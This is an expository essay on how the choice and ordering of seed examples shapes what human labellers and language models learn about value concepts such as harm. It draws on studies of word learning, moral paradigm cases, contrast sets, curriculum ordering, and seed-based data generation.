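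Each of those experiments had about 20 participants, and larger ones have mostly contradicted their results. *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015), an unpublished study of 511 people, found the narrowing both when examples appeared together and when they appeared in sequence. It also found the narrowing when the three pictures were identical, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat each picture as a separate draw.

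Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments with 50 people in each, varying four details that had differed between the earlier studies. They reproduced both the original effect and the reversal. Of the four details, only the order of the trials reliably changed the size of the effect. When people saw a single example of one word before three examples of another, the narrowing was large, even with photographs shown one at a time. It disappeared or reversed when the trials with three examples came first, as they had in Spencer and colleagues' sequential experiments.

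Lewis and Frank think that people who have just seen three green peppers treat a single green pepper on a later trial as the fourth in a series. They then interpret its name narrowly too, so responses to one example and to three no longer differ. This happened even when the single pepper had a different name. If the same is true of value concepts, an annotator who has learned "violence" from three examples of injury may interpret a single example of "harm" more narrowly than the guideline's author expects.

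The timing of examples still has some effect. *Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials each person saw first. Three examples narrowed the meaning whether they appeared together or in sequence, but people generalised somewhat more broadly from a sequence. The number of examples had an effect several times larger than their timing did.

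Caplan explains both effects with a model in which the learner builds a category from the features that stand out when an example is first seen, and revises it only if later examples don't fit. The learner never compares a full set of hypotheses. When three Dalmatians are seen together, their spots stand out from the beginning. When they come one at a time, the learner forms the idea of a dog from the first, and the next two fit that idea, so there is little reason to change it. If this model is right, the first example has a special influence that the size principle doesn't predict.

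The dispute matters less when a teacher uses varied examples. In Spencer and colleagues' data, people who saw three different breeds chose 92% of the other dogs when the photographs appeared together and 90% when they appeared in sequence. Timing made a difference only when the examples were nearly identical. A teacher who wants to convey a broad concept can therefore rely more safely on varying the examples than on how they are displayed.

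### From words to moral rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues apply the size principle to moral learning. A rule against injuring people might forbid only causing an injury, or it might also forbid letting one happen. Nichols calls the first kind of rule act-based in *Rational rules*. Every violation of the act-based rule also violates the wider one, just as every Dalmatian is also a dog. If a child sees adults object only when someone causes an injury, that pattern is more likely under the act-based rule than under the wider one.

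In the experiments described in a blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking a rule by doing something that caused an outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants needed only one sample violation to infer that a rule was act-based.

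The size principle alone does not easily explain so much confidence from one example. If there are 20 ways of causing the outcome and 20 more of allowing it, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, or 67%. Some psychologists would add an inborn bias towards act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people expect new rules to be act-based because most of the rules they have learned are. If people start out favouring an act-based rule by 4 to 1, one example raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

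These experiments are closer to value concepts than the photographs of dogs, and they expose a gap in the seeds used so far. The broken arm, the burn, the insult and the night of worry vary widely in severity and include both bodily and emotional harm, but the learner might picture somebody doing something to the victim in each case. A carer who forgets to give a patient water for a day causes harm without doing anything. A learner given those four seeds could easily leave out neglect, so a policy that covers neglect should include an example of it. The seeds need to vary in every respect in which the concept is meant to extend, not only in severity.

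### Paradigm cases on a moral map

The size principle depends on how much a concept covers. The position of individual examples matters more in the work of the philosopher Martin Peterson, who based a method for applied ethics on the choice of cases. Peterson (2017) treats moral principles as geometric objects and concrete moral problems as points in a space. The more morally similar two problems are, the closer their points are.

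Some of the points are paradigm cases, which are clear examples of where a principle applies. Every other case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. This is the nearest-prototype calculation again, with principles replacing the labels "harm" and "not harm", and it divides the space into cells, forming a Voronoi tessellation. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson proposes five principles for judging technologies: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.

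Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book, quotes two procedures for finding the paradigm cases. One chooses them before the analysis:

1. Collect cases where there is little or no doubt about what someone ought to do and why.
2. For each case, identify the principle that best accounts for the verdict.
3. Compare all the cases for similarity, including the doubtful ones.
4. Use the clear cases as the centres of the cells, and assign every other case to the nearest centre.

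The other procedure starts from cases that people feel reasonably sure about, identifies the principle behind each one, and only then places the paradigm, at the average position of the cases that share a principle. The paradigm therefore need not be a real case, and it moves as the principle covers new cases.

How long a first example matters depends on how a policy sets its standard case. If the policy uses a broken arm as its standard case of harm, the broken arm keeps its full influence no matter how many cases follow. If the standard is an average of the cases so far, each new case reduces the broken arm's influence. A policy's author can choose between these by stating whether later decisions may change the standard.

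### Do people share a moral map?

Peterson's method requires people to judge how similar two cases are "from a moral point of view". Shrader-Frechette, in a 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that this question has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect the cases should be similar. One person might compare two technologies by how catastrophic a failure would be, and another by how fairly they distribute risk. Averaging their ratings would combine answers to different questions. Lokhorst raises the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues that people might have in mind.

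A small example shows how much this could matter. Rate three cases from 0 to 10 for how much the victim loses and how much deception is involved:

| Case | Loss | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Scam that takes someone's savings (paradigm of harm) | 9 | 9 |
| Surprise party (paradigm of non-harm) | 0 | 5 |
| Towed-car prank (new case) | 1 | 8 |

Someone who compares the cases by loss will conclude that the prank is not harm, because it is 1 point from the party and 8 from the scam. Someone who compares them by deception will conclude that it is harm, because it is 3 points from the party and 1 from the scam. These two people agree about both paradigms and every number in the table, and disagree only about which column matters.

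Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, responded with data from 475 engineering students. The students read ten short descriptions of real problems, such as the Challenger disaster and internet censorship in China, with two intended as paradigms for each of the five principles. They chose a principle for every case and rated the moral similarity of all 45 possible pairs. About half did the ratings before seeing the principles. Verheyen and Peterson kept 392 responses after excluding careless and confused ones.

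They then used multidimensional scaling, which places cases on a map so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. On the maps made from average ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together, and it made little difference whether the students had already seen the principles. The maps needed three dimensions because autonomy and fairness overlapped in two. The average ratings were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

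This answers the strongest version of the objection, because ratings based on unrelated ideas of similarity would not have produced the same map twice. But it doesn't show that individuals share the map. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other, and 9% of students assigned all ten cases to the intended principles. In random samples of 20 students, 30% to 41% of the two-dimensional maps failed at least one test for real structure. A policy team of four or five people therefore shouldn't assume that their shared sense of similarity would match anyone else's.

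The survey provides even less evidence about boundaries. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the maps were no better than chance. The structure came mainly from the closeness of the paired cases. The maps represented large differences less accurately than small ones, and a boundary between principles depends on the large ones. It is also unclear what a correct boundary would be here, and Verheyen and Peterson say that their results describe people's moral opinions without showing which opinions are right.

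Shrader-Frechette also argues that what Peterson's descriptions left out helped determine the answers, since they were only 100 to 200 words long. The description of greenhouse gas emissions in his original study mentioned sustainability but not, for example, that poor countries cause the least warming and suffer the most from it. Unsurprisingly, most people chose sustainability. A teacher writing seed examples likewise chooses a seed's position partly by choosing which facts to mention. "He broke her arm" teaches bodily injury, while "he broke her arm after she told him to stop" might also teach lack of agreement.

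With two or more paradigms on each side, a teacher can also find the cases that the seeds leave unsettled before a learner has to judge them. Verheyen and Peterson suggest drawing the boundary once for every combination of paradigms and counting how often a case lands on each side. Suppose the harms on the severity scale are at 4 and 9 and the non-harms at 1 and 2. The four possible pairs of a harm and a non-harm put the boundary at 2.5, 3, 5 and 5.5. A case at 7 is harm in all four, the prank at 4 in two, and a case at 2.8 in only one.

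### What a near miss adds

In 1970, Patrick Winston described a program that learned what an arch is from drawings of toy blocks. It started from one example, two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and then relied heavily on what Winston called near misses, which are contrast cases that lack one essential feature. When the program was shown uprights that touched, labeled "not an arch", it learned that there must be a gap between them. When it was shown the third block lying on the ground, it learned that the uprights must support that block. The program would have learned much less from a heap of blocks, because a heap differs from an arch in many ways and the program couldn't have told which of them mattered.

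A near miss can settle questions about a value concept that typical cases leave open. Suppose ten seed examples of harm are all assaults, such as a punch, a deliberate burn and a shove down the stairs. In each, somebody damages another person's body without their agreement. A learner might conclude that harm is bodily damage, or that it is doing something to people without their agreement. Say each reading covers 40 kinds of case, and some kinds fall under both.

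The size principle can't help here, because the readings are the same size. Each assault multiplies both by 1/40, so after ten assaults the odds are still even. Now add a pair of cases:

- A surgeon removes a patient's appendix with her permission. This is not harm.
- A surgeon removes the appendix of a patient who has refused the operation. This is harm.

Cutting someone open damages their body, so the permitted operation counts as harm on the bodily-damage reading. If 1% of labels are mistakes, the label "not harm" has a probability of 1% on that reading and 99% on the agreement reading. Seeing this label therefore raises the probability of the agreement reading from 50% to 99%, which ten typical cases could not do.

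An operation performed despite the patient's refusal teaches an ideal learner nothing new, since it is harm on both readings. It is still worth including for learners who compare cases, because it differs from the permitted operation only in whether the patient consented. A stabbing also differs from the permitted operation in its purpose, its setting and the training of the person with the knife, and any of these might explain why the permitted operation isn't harm.

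A pair of contrasting cases rules out one reading of a concept, but the remaining readings may also be wrong. For example, a learner who takes "harm" to mean anything done to people without their agreement would count a surprise party as harm unless the teacher gives a further contrast. Listing the most plausible wrong readings before choosing contrast cases makes it easier to see which ones each case would rule out.

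Xu and Tenenbaum observe that people often learn words without any negative examples, which is consistent with the calculation above. When one reading is a subset of another, as Dalmatians are of dogs, several positive examples from the narrower reading are enough to make it likely. When two readings only partly overlap, as damage and lack of agreement do, distinguishing them requires a case that fits one but not the other. That case can be a positive example, such as the towed-car prank labelled "harm", or a negative one, such as the permitted operation.

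### Evidence from language data

Researchers on language models have used the same idea, first for testing. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), experts made small changes to test questions from ten existing datasets that usually changed the correct answer. Models did considerably worse on the altered questions, in some cases by around 25 percentage points. They had learned something that worked on typical cases but failed close to the boundary.

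Training on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels can help. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to rewrite film reviews so that a positive review became negative, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones. Those trained on both did well on both and relied less on irrelevant words, such as names of film genres.

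However, the benefit does not always extend to unfamiliar material. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports this result for rewritten pairs on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One likely reason is that people rewriting examples tend to make the same few kinds of change, such as adding "not". The calculation about surgery suggests the same limit. A contrast case shows only whether the feature it changes matters, so ten pairs that all vary permission would teach nothing about neglect or deception.

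These models were trained on thousands of examples, and their tasks had fairly clear answers, so neither result shows how one or two contrast cases about harm would work in a prompt or guideline.

### Central, extreme or borderline cases

Suppose the teacher's own boundary is at 3.5 on the severity scale, with harms spread evenly from there up to 10 and non-harms spread evenly down to 0. A prototype learner who sees one harm and one non-harm puts the boundary halfway between them:

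| Seeds | Harm | Non-harm | Learner's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 6.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Extreme | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Borderline | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Extreme harm, borderline non-harm | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |

Central seeds miss mild harms here because harm covers more of the scale than non-harm, so its centre is further from the true boundary. Extreme seeds miss more. The last row gives the worst result, and a teacher could easily make this mistake by picking the most serious harm available and then a mild tease as the contrast. The teacher means the tease to show where harm stops, but it raises the learned boundary because the harm it is paired with is so far away.

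Borderline seeds look ideal in the table only because the cases there differ only in severity. Real cases also differ in ways that don't matter, such as how public they are. Suppose the borderline harm is a humiliating remark at a meeting, with severity 4 and publicity 6, and the borderline non-harm is a tease at home, with severity 3 and publicity 2. The learner must then classify a beating at home, with severity 9 and publicity 1. Adding the differences on both scales puts the beating 10 points from the harm and 7 from the non-harm, so the learner classifies it as non-harm.

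Central seeds with the same difference in publicity classify the beating correctly, at 7.25 points from the harm and 8.25 from the non-harm, because their difference in severity is large enough to outweigh the irrelevant difference in publicity. Borderline seeds also work if they are matched for publicity. With both at 2, the beating is 6 points from the harm and 7 from the non-harm. It is therefore safest to match borderline seeds, though some mismatch is acceptable between central ones.

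The effect of a borderline case also depends on how the learner uses examples. The condensed nearest neighbour algorithm keeps an example only if its stored cases misclassify it, so it tends to collect cases near the boundary. For a learner who averages examples, a borderline case that arrives among many typical ones may barely move the boundary. If there are nine non-harms at 1, adding a tenth at 3 raises their average only to 1.2 and moves the boundary by 0.1. The same case would move the boundary by a full point for a learner who relies on the nearest remembered case.

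Experiments on people give some support to starting with clear cases. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught novices to tell normal breast scans from scans showing tumours. Some trained only on fairly unambiguous scans, and others on a representative range. The first group did better when both were tested on a range of scans, but had trouble with scans very unlike those in their training. Hornsby and Love argue that people judge a new case by recalling a few old ones, and that confusing cases in memory make this less reliable.

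In machine learning, whether easy or hard examples are more useful depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found that when cutting down a large training set, it was best to keep the hard examples, since the easy ones repeated what the model had already learned. When there was little data, it was best to keep the easy ones, because a model can't learn the general pattern from hard examples alone. A handful of seed examples is very little data, which favours central cases. But a pretrained model or an adult annotator has already learned the general pattern of harm, so borderline cases may be useful to them much sooner.

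*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) suggests mixing easy examples with ones where a model's confidence in the correct label varies during training. Models trained on only the third of the data where confidence varied most did about as well on familiar tests as models trained on everything, and often better on unfamiliar ones. But with much smaller sets, models needed some easy examples to learn at all. The examples that models kept getting wrong were often mislabelled.

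That last result is especially worrying for borderline moral cases, where the teacher may be as unsure of the label as the learner. If three colleagues disagree about whether the prank is harm, using it as a seed fixes one answer to a question the policy hasn't settled. A central case carries less of this risk, and so does a contrast pair whose labels everyone agrees on, as most people would for the two operations. Such a pair can still lie close to the boundary, because a single fact, whether the patient said yes, can move a case across it.

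## Putting the cases in order

A learner will eventually see every case a teacher has chosen, but the teacher still has to decide the order. The teacher could start with typical harms and add unusual ones later, or show the full range from the beginning. Exceptions, such as a surgeon's incision, could also come early or late.

### Typical members first

In *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction*, Elio and Anderson (1984) expected people to learn best if every batch of examples showed the full range. They wrote descriptions of the members of two imaginary clubs, the Dolphins and the Koalas, giving each member's job, marital status, level of education, hobby and taste in music. No single feature determined which club someone belonged to, but some were more common in one club than the other. Each club had 40 members, 16 of the most common type and the rest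 of four rarer types.

In experiment 1, 45 students studied the members in four batches, with feedback on each answer. After every batch, they classified members without feedback and rated how typical each one seemed. For some students, every batch had the same mix of types as the whole club. Others started with a batch in which 8 of the 10 members from each club were of the common type, and saw most of the rarer types later. The remaining students had this batch third. The last batch was the same for everyone.

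| Order of the batches | Final accuracy | Typicality score |
|---|---|---|
| Representative throughout | 80% | 2.22 |
| Typical members first | 91% | 3.55 |
| Typical members third | 84% | 2.70 |

The typicality score is a student's average rating for members they classified correctly minus the average for those they misclassified. It differed significantly between the orders, but the difference in accuracy was only marginal (p = 0.09). Students who started with typical members also gave higher typicality ratings to the clubs' prototypes, which they had never studied, so they had probably done more than memorise individual members.

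The advantage disappeared in experiment 2, which used the same procedure except that the 40 students wrote down after each batch what they thought decided membership. Final accuracy was 86% with typical members first and 84% with representative batches. Elio and Anderson also tried starting with an even narrower batch, and accuracy fell to 76%, though with ten students per order none of these differences was significant. One student who started with the narrow batch wrote that the "Koala Club is letting in a higher class of people now". An annotator whose first ten examples of harm are all bruises and fractures might likewise think the policy has changed when a later one is an insult.

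Elio and Anderson suspected that the written question had made students look for rules. After each batch in experiment 3, they asked half of the 64 students to mark which features were relevant to each club.

| Final accuracy | Representative throughout | Typical members first |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which features were relevant | 87% | 77% |
| Not asked | 80% | 83% |

The best order therefore depended on how people approached the task. The interaction was significant but small, and it did not appear for the prototypes, which all four groups classified with 94% accuracy. Even among students who were not asked about features, starting with typical members gave an advantage of only 3 percentage points, compared with 11 in experiment 1.

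Elio and Anderson's explanation is that people who look for a rule remember only the features they currently think matter. After seeing a batch of typical members, they dismiss features they will need for the rarer types. When their rule starts to fail, they remember too little about the earlier cases to repair it, so they can get stuck on an early hypothesis. People who aren't looking for a rule remember more of each case and can broaden their idea of the club as the cases become more varied.

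Most people who learn a value concept from a written guideline are looking for a rule, especially if they have to give a reason for each label. These experiments are weak evidence for showing such people the full range of harms from the beginning.

### Rules before exceptions

The clubs had no simple rule, but many policies have one, with a few exceptions. In 2009, Mathy and Feldman compared ways of ordering the cases in such categories. People learned faster when the cases that followed the rule came before the exceptions than when consecutive cases were as similar or as different as possible.

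Order also affects how people judge cases they haven't seen. Mathy and Feldman (2016), in *The influence of presentation order on category transfer*, found that people classified new items differently depending on whether their training items were ordered by the rule or by similarity. *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* reports that, among 216 people, those who saw the exceptions last classified new items more in line with the rule, though by then they were no more accurate than the others on the items they had studied. A teacher who puts the rule first when teaching a value concept should therefore be confident that it is the right rule to extend to new cases.

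The most detailed evidence comes from Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They had 207 people learn by trial and error to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Everyone completed five blocks of 48 trials, including 60 trials with these exceptions, and then took a test without feedback.

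| Order | Exceptions in each block | Score from using the simple rule alone | Learned the rule and its exceptions | Used only the rule at the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | Falls from 100% to 50% | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| Mixed | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 75% throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| Exceptions front-loaded | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | Rises from 50% to 100% | 19.4% | 56.9% |

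The scores in the table, which follow from the number of exceptions, may explain part of the difference. With a mixed order, someone who looks only at the wings is right three times out of four and may be satisfied with that. When exceptions are introduced gradually, the same person does worse in every block, until the rule is no better than guessing. When most exceptions come early, the rule works better over time, so the person has less and less reason to remember them.

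Rubruck and colleagues propose a deeper mechanism, based on small neural networks trained on the same sequences of trials. Each network had 32 hidden units (the components between its input and its answer) and began with no knowledge of the task. The networks quickly learned the simple rule and stopped responding to the features that didn't matter for it. Those features were then hard to recover, because training adjusts a connection according to how much it contributed to an error, and a feature that produces almost no activity contributes almost nothing. A growing share of exceptions made the networks respond to these features again.

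The gradual order seems to help people escape the rule, even though it begins with the rule alone. In the second block, 87.5% of the people in the gradual condition were using only the rule. Many people in the mixed condition also settled on it, and fewer of them moved on. On this account, the gradual order helps people recover from oversimplifying but doesn't prevent it.

Rubruck and colleagues tested a prediction of this account with another 1,027 people. Before the main task, some participants practised a rule about one feature of a different set of bugs, and others practised a rule that combined two. People used to attending to one feature should have more to unlearn and so benefit more from the gradual order. By the last block, the gradual order had raised the share who knew the rule and its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% among people who had practised with one feature, and from 51.4%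 to 73.4% among those who had practised with two. A moderator who has spent a year flagging only physical threats might similarly benefit more from a gradual introduction to a broader concept of harm.

Recency may explain some of the differences in the main experiment, since exceptions made up half of the last block in the gradual order and none of it in the front-loaded order. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the usual 25% exceptions. The gradual order's advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, and the harm from front-loading disappeared. They did not repeat this check with people, so the 19.4% may partly reflect the 48 trials without exceptions just before the test.

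Delaying an exception doesn't always help people learn it. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) taught people to sort flowers and held back the two exceptions until the second of three blocks. The delay improved test accuracy on only one of them. Converted into percentages, the paper's estimates put accuracy on that flower at about 70% with the delay and 31% without it. The other exception looked more like the rest of its own category, and people did about equally well on it either way. A delay should help with an exception like a permitted surgical operation, which looks like a wounding.

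### Ordering cases for human labellers

The order in which people label real messages can directly affect their value judgements. In a conference presentation, Eckman (2022) reported some evidence of this from tweets. People labelled 51% of a group of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech after seeing less hateful ones, but 33% after seeing more hateful ones. Severe cases seem to make moderate ones look mild, so a labeller who starts with killings and beatings may set a higher threshold for what counts as harm.

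Labellers' judgements can also drift when nobody has deliberately ordered the cases. In a study presented at Destatis' 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, people labelled random batches of 50 tweets. They were less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive later in a batch. They may have grown tired, got used to the language or improved at the task, but the pattern alone doesn't show which.

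However, starting with easy cases can save time. In *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021) asked 40 volunteers to match tweets about Covid-19 to common misconceptions. Ordering the tweets by a simple estimate of difficulty significantly reduced labelling time while keeping quality high. "Easy" in that study meant easy to read or quick to label, which is different from being a severe or typical case.

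These results suggest training labellers separately from the real work, in the following steps:

1. **Write down the simplest rule that gets most cases right, and list the cases it gets wrong.** For harm, the rule might be that somebody gets hurt or upset. It wrongly includes an operation the patient agreed to, and it misses secret filming that the victim never discovers. If no simple rule gets most cases right, use representative batches from the beginning.
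2. **Start with cases that follow the rule but differ in other ways.** The harms should include injuries, insults and neglect, at several levels of severity. This keeps the rule clear without the narrow start that hurt Elio and Anderson's rule-seekers.
3. **Mix harms with non-harms.** In *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization*, 20% of people who saw one category at a time later classified new items more or less at random, compared with 8% of those who saw the categories alternate. The alternation should be irregular, so that labellers can't guess the answer from the pattern.
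4. **Add exceptions gradually, with feedback after every answer.** In batches of eight, the bug experiment's schedule would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions. Tell labellers that the standard has been the same all along.
5. **Finish with a batch that has as many exceptions as the real work.** Otherwise people may expect an exception every other time.
6. **Shuffle the real messages separately for each labeller.** Contrast and drift will still affect individual labels, but they won't push the same message in the same direction for everyone.

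The schedule assumes dozens of training cases. A guideline with four examples is too short to establish a rule and then correct it, and a labeller who stops reading after two will have learned only the rule. It is safer there to put the exception next to the case it resembles. The people sorting bugs also had to learn everything from feedback, so the order of the cases may matter much less when a guideline states and explains the exceptions. The benefit may not extend to every learner, since Rubruck and colleagues cite work in which delaying exceptions helped adults but not children.

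### Ordering examples in a prompt

The case for delaying exceptions is weak when the learner is a language model reading a prompt. The model has all the examples before it gives its first answer, so it doesn't spend several blocks being rewarded for a rule that is too simple. Its weights don't change either, so the mechanism that kept the small networks from learning a neglected feature later in training doesn't apply.

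A sensible layout is still to state the rule, show cases that follow it, and then pair each exception with the case it most resembles. This makes the prompt easier for people to check, but none of these experiments shows that it helps a model draw a better boundary. The developer should test this layout and several shuffled versions on the same borderline cases, and average the answers across orders if they differ.

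### Ordering examples in fine-tuning

Shuffling should be the default for fine-tuning. Rubruck and colleagues note that such orderings don't reliably help deep networks, and that developers normally train on examples in random order. Their networks were tiny, started from scratch and saw only 240 trials each, whereas a pretrained language model is far larger and already has a concept of harm.

Even in the small networks, the gradual order had a cost. It raised accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 percentage points but lowered accuracy on cases that followed the rule by 2.4. With a quarter of cases being exceptions, the two cancel out:

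0.25 × 7.1 − 0.75 × 2.4 ≈ 0

If exceptions are rarer than that, the order does more harm than good. The extra mixed block at the end removed the harm and kept part of the benefit, so a developer who trains in stages should finish with a shuffled mixture.

Experiments with larger models give little reason to train in stages. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained six language models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic problems, using both fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning. They compared random order with several schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and kept the amount of training the same. No schedule had a consistent advantage. On the hardest problems of one type, for example, a model with a billion parameters got 53% right after reinforcement learning in random order and 52% after reinforcement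 learning in easy-to-hard order.

That study didn't directly test putting rules before exceptions. Its hard problems needed more steps than the easy ones but followed the same rules, so the models had nothing to unlearn. Cases of harm are also more ambiguous than arithmetic, and Mordig and colleagues say that ordering might work differently where difficulty is less clearly defined.

Order may affect how smoothly training goes even when it doesn't improve the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports that a model learning to design neural networks reached similar peak results at most stages whether the stages came in random or planned order. But with the random order, it at one point produced no working designs in 15 attempts, which never happened with the planned order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026)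 found that order affected stability most in the smallest models.

A developer who wants to try a rule-first order for the concept of harm should therefore compare it with a shuffled run that has the same numbers of updates and exceptions.

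## When the first examples are used to label or generate more data

Shuffling a training set removes any effect of the order of its examples, but the first examples may already have determined what the set contains. Suppose a developer shows the broken arm and the burn to a group of writers, or to a language model, and asks for a thousand more cases of harm. If most of the new cases are fractures, burns and bruises, a model trained on them in any order is likely to learn a narrow concept of harm.

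The new cases also make the seeds' influence harder to undo. On the severity scale, a learner that averages its examples and has seen harms at 8 and 9 puts the boundary at 4.75. Adding ten insults at 4 would lower it to 2.88. But if the developer has already added a thousand generated harms with an average severity of 8.5, the same ten insults lower the boundary only to 4.73. The learner counts each generated case as separate evidence, even though the thousand cases add little information to the two seeds.

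### Examples in annotation instructions

Researchers often build datasets for language models by paying people to write questions, with instructions that include a few examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied how often the wording of those examples recurred in 14 datasets. They identified the most common pattern in each set of instructions, such as "how long did", and searched for it in the questions people wrote. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples followed the pattern, and so did 60.5% of the collected data.

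In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the instructions. In one dataset, "What is the name" or a close variant appeared in about 36% of the instruction examples and about 59% of the questions people wrote. Those five datasets had relatively many instruction examples, so adding more may not solve the problem.

Some of this repetition would have happened anyway, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To find out how much, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions.

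| What the students wrote | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions using "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Reference questions using "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns among duration questions | 10 | 4 |
| Different patterns among reference questions | 9 | 5 |

The researchers then trained models on seven of the datasets. Smaller models trained only on questions that followed the pattern averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions that also followed it, and 42.2 on the rest. For larger models, which were still tiny by current standards, the scores were 54.5 and 50.0. Training on the full datasets narrowed the gaps to 4.0 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones.

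In a dataset of arithmetic questions, the pattern was to ask how many yards, points or touchdowns there were. A model trained only on questions that fit this pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 78.9 on the rest, so those questions were no harder to learn. The first score was low because the training data had included no questions like them.

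A test set written from the same instructions can hide this kind of gap. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of injuries but only 40% of cases of distress. If the test set has nine injuries for every case of distress, the classifier finds 89.5% of the harms. If real messages contain equal numbers of each, it finds 67.5%.

The patterns in these datasets were in the wording, so applying the result to moral content is an inference. The result also applies mainly to people who write new cases. When annotators label existing messages, a guideline's examples can affect only the labels, not which messages arrive.

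### Growing a set from a few seeds

Before large language models, engineers often built word lists by bootstrapping, in which a program starts with a few seeds and uses the growing list to find new members. To collect the names of drugs, for example, it would:

1. start with a few known drugs, such as heparin and penicillin;
2. find the phrases that tend to surround those words;
3. look for other words in the same phrases and add the best candidates to the list;
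4. go back to step 2 with the longer list.

If a program collecting women's first names adds Rose and Iris, it may pick up phrases about gardens and then add other flowers. Researchers call this semantic drift. Rose and Iris are women's names, but they are ambiguous examples.

McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, measured the effect of seeds on two such programs. They used 16 million medical abstracts and ten categories, including drugs, diseases and symptoms. They ran each program ten times from different random seeds, all of them correct members of their categories. Depending on the seeds, 58.3% to 78.8% of the first 100 terms the weaker program collected were correct, compared with 79.3% to 93.5% for the stronger program. How well a seed set worked in one program was almost unrelated to how well it worked in the other.

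The seeds chosen by McIntosh and Curran's experts did better than all ten random sets in the weaker program, but only about average in the stronger one. In *Helping editors choose better seed sets for entity set expansion*, Vyas, Pantel and Crestan (2009) found that human editors generally chose seeds that did well below the average random set. Removing the right seeds improved results by as much as 46% on average, so a smaller set can be better. Results depended on how typical and how ambiguous the seeds were, and on how much of the category they covered. McIntosh and Curran's experts had deliberately avoided ambiguous seeds, which may be why theirs did better. The broken arm and the burn are typical harms, but they are ambiguous and cover little of the concept.

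Results also got worse as the lists grew. With the experts' seeds, the stronger program's precision was 90.3% for the first 200 terms and 62.0% for terms 801 to 1,000. For genetic mutations, only 33.0% of those later terms were correct.

Errors can compound in the same way when a language model writes new cases of harm from earlier ones. Suppose it starts with ten correct seeds and uses each case as the pattern for two more. Assume that 5% of the cases modelled on a correct case are wrong, and that every case modelled on a wrong one is also wrong. The expected share of correct cases in batch t is then 0.95^t:

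| Batch | Cases | Wrong cases, on average | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 3 | 80 | 11 | 14% |
| 4 | 160 | 30 | 19% |
| 5 | 320 | 72 | 23% |

About 118 of the 620 new cases are wrong, compared with 31 if the model had written them all directly from the seeds. If one of the ten seeds had also been wrong, about 169 would be wrong. The errors may be hard to notice because each step can be small. A model might go from a public insult to a cruel book review, and from there to a lukewarm one, labelling all three "harm". In practice, models often see several examples at once, so correct cases can outweigh a wrong one and errors may spread more slowly.

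### Training data written by a language model

Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, used GPT-3 to expand 175 seed tasks written by people into training data with about 52,000 new instructions. Each prompt contained eight existing tasks, six written by people and two by the model. Including the human tasks each time helped keep the model from imitating only its own output. A filter removed instructions whose wording was too similar to any already in the set.

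But examples can differ in wording and still cover the same kind of case. "He fell off a ladder and broke his wrist" and "A dog bit her ankle" share almost no words, but both describe bodily injuries. Using several models to write the cases may not add much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests.

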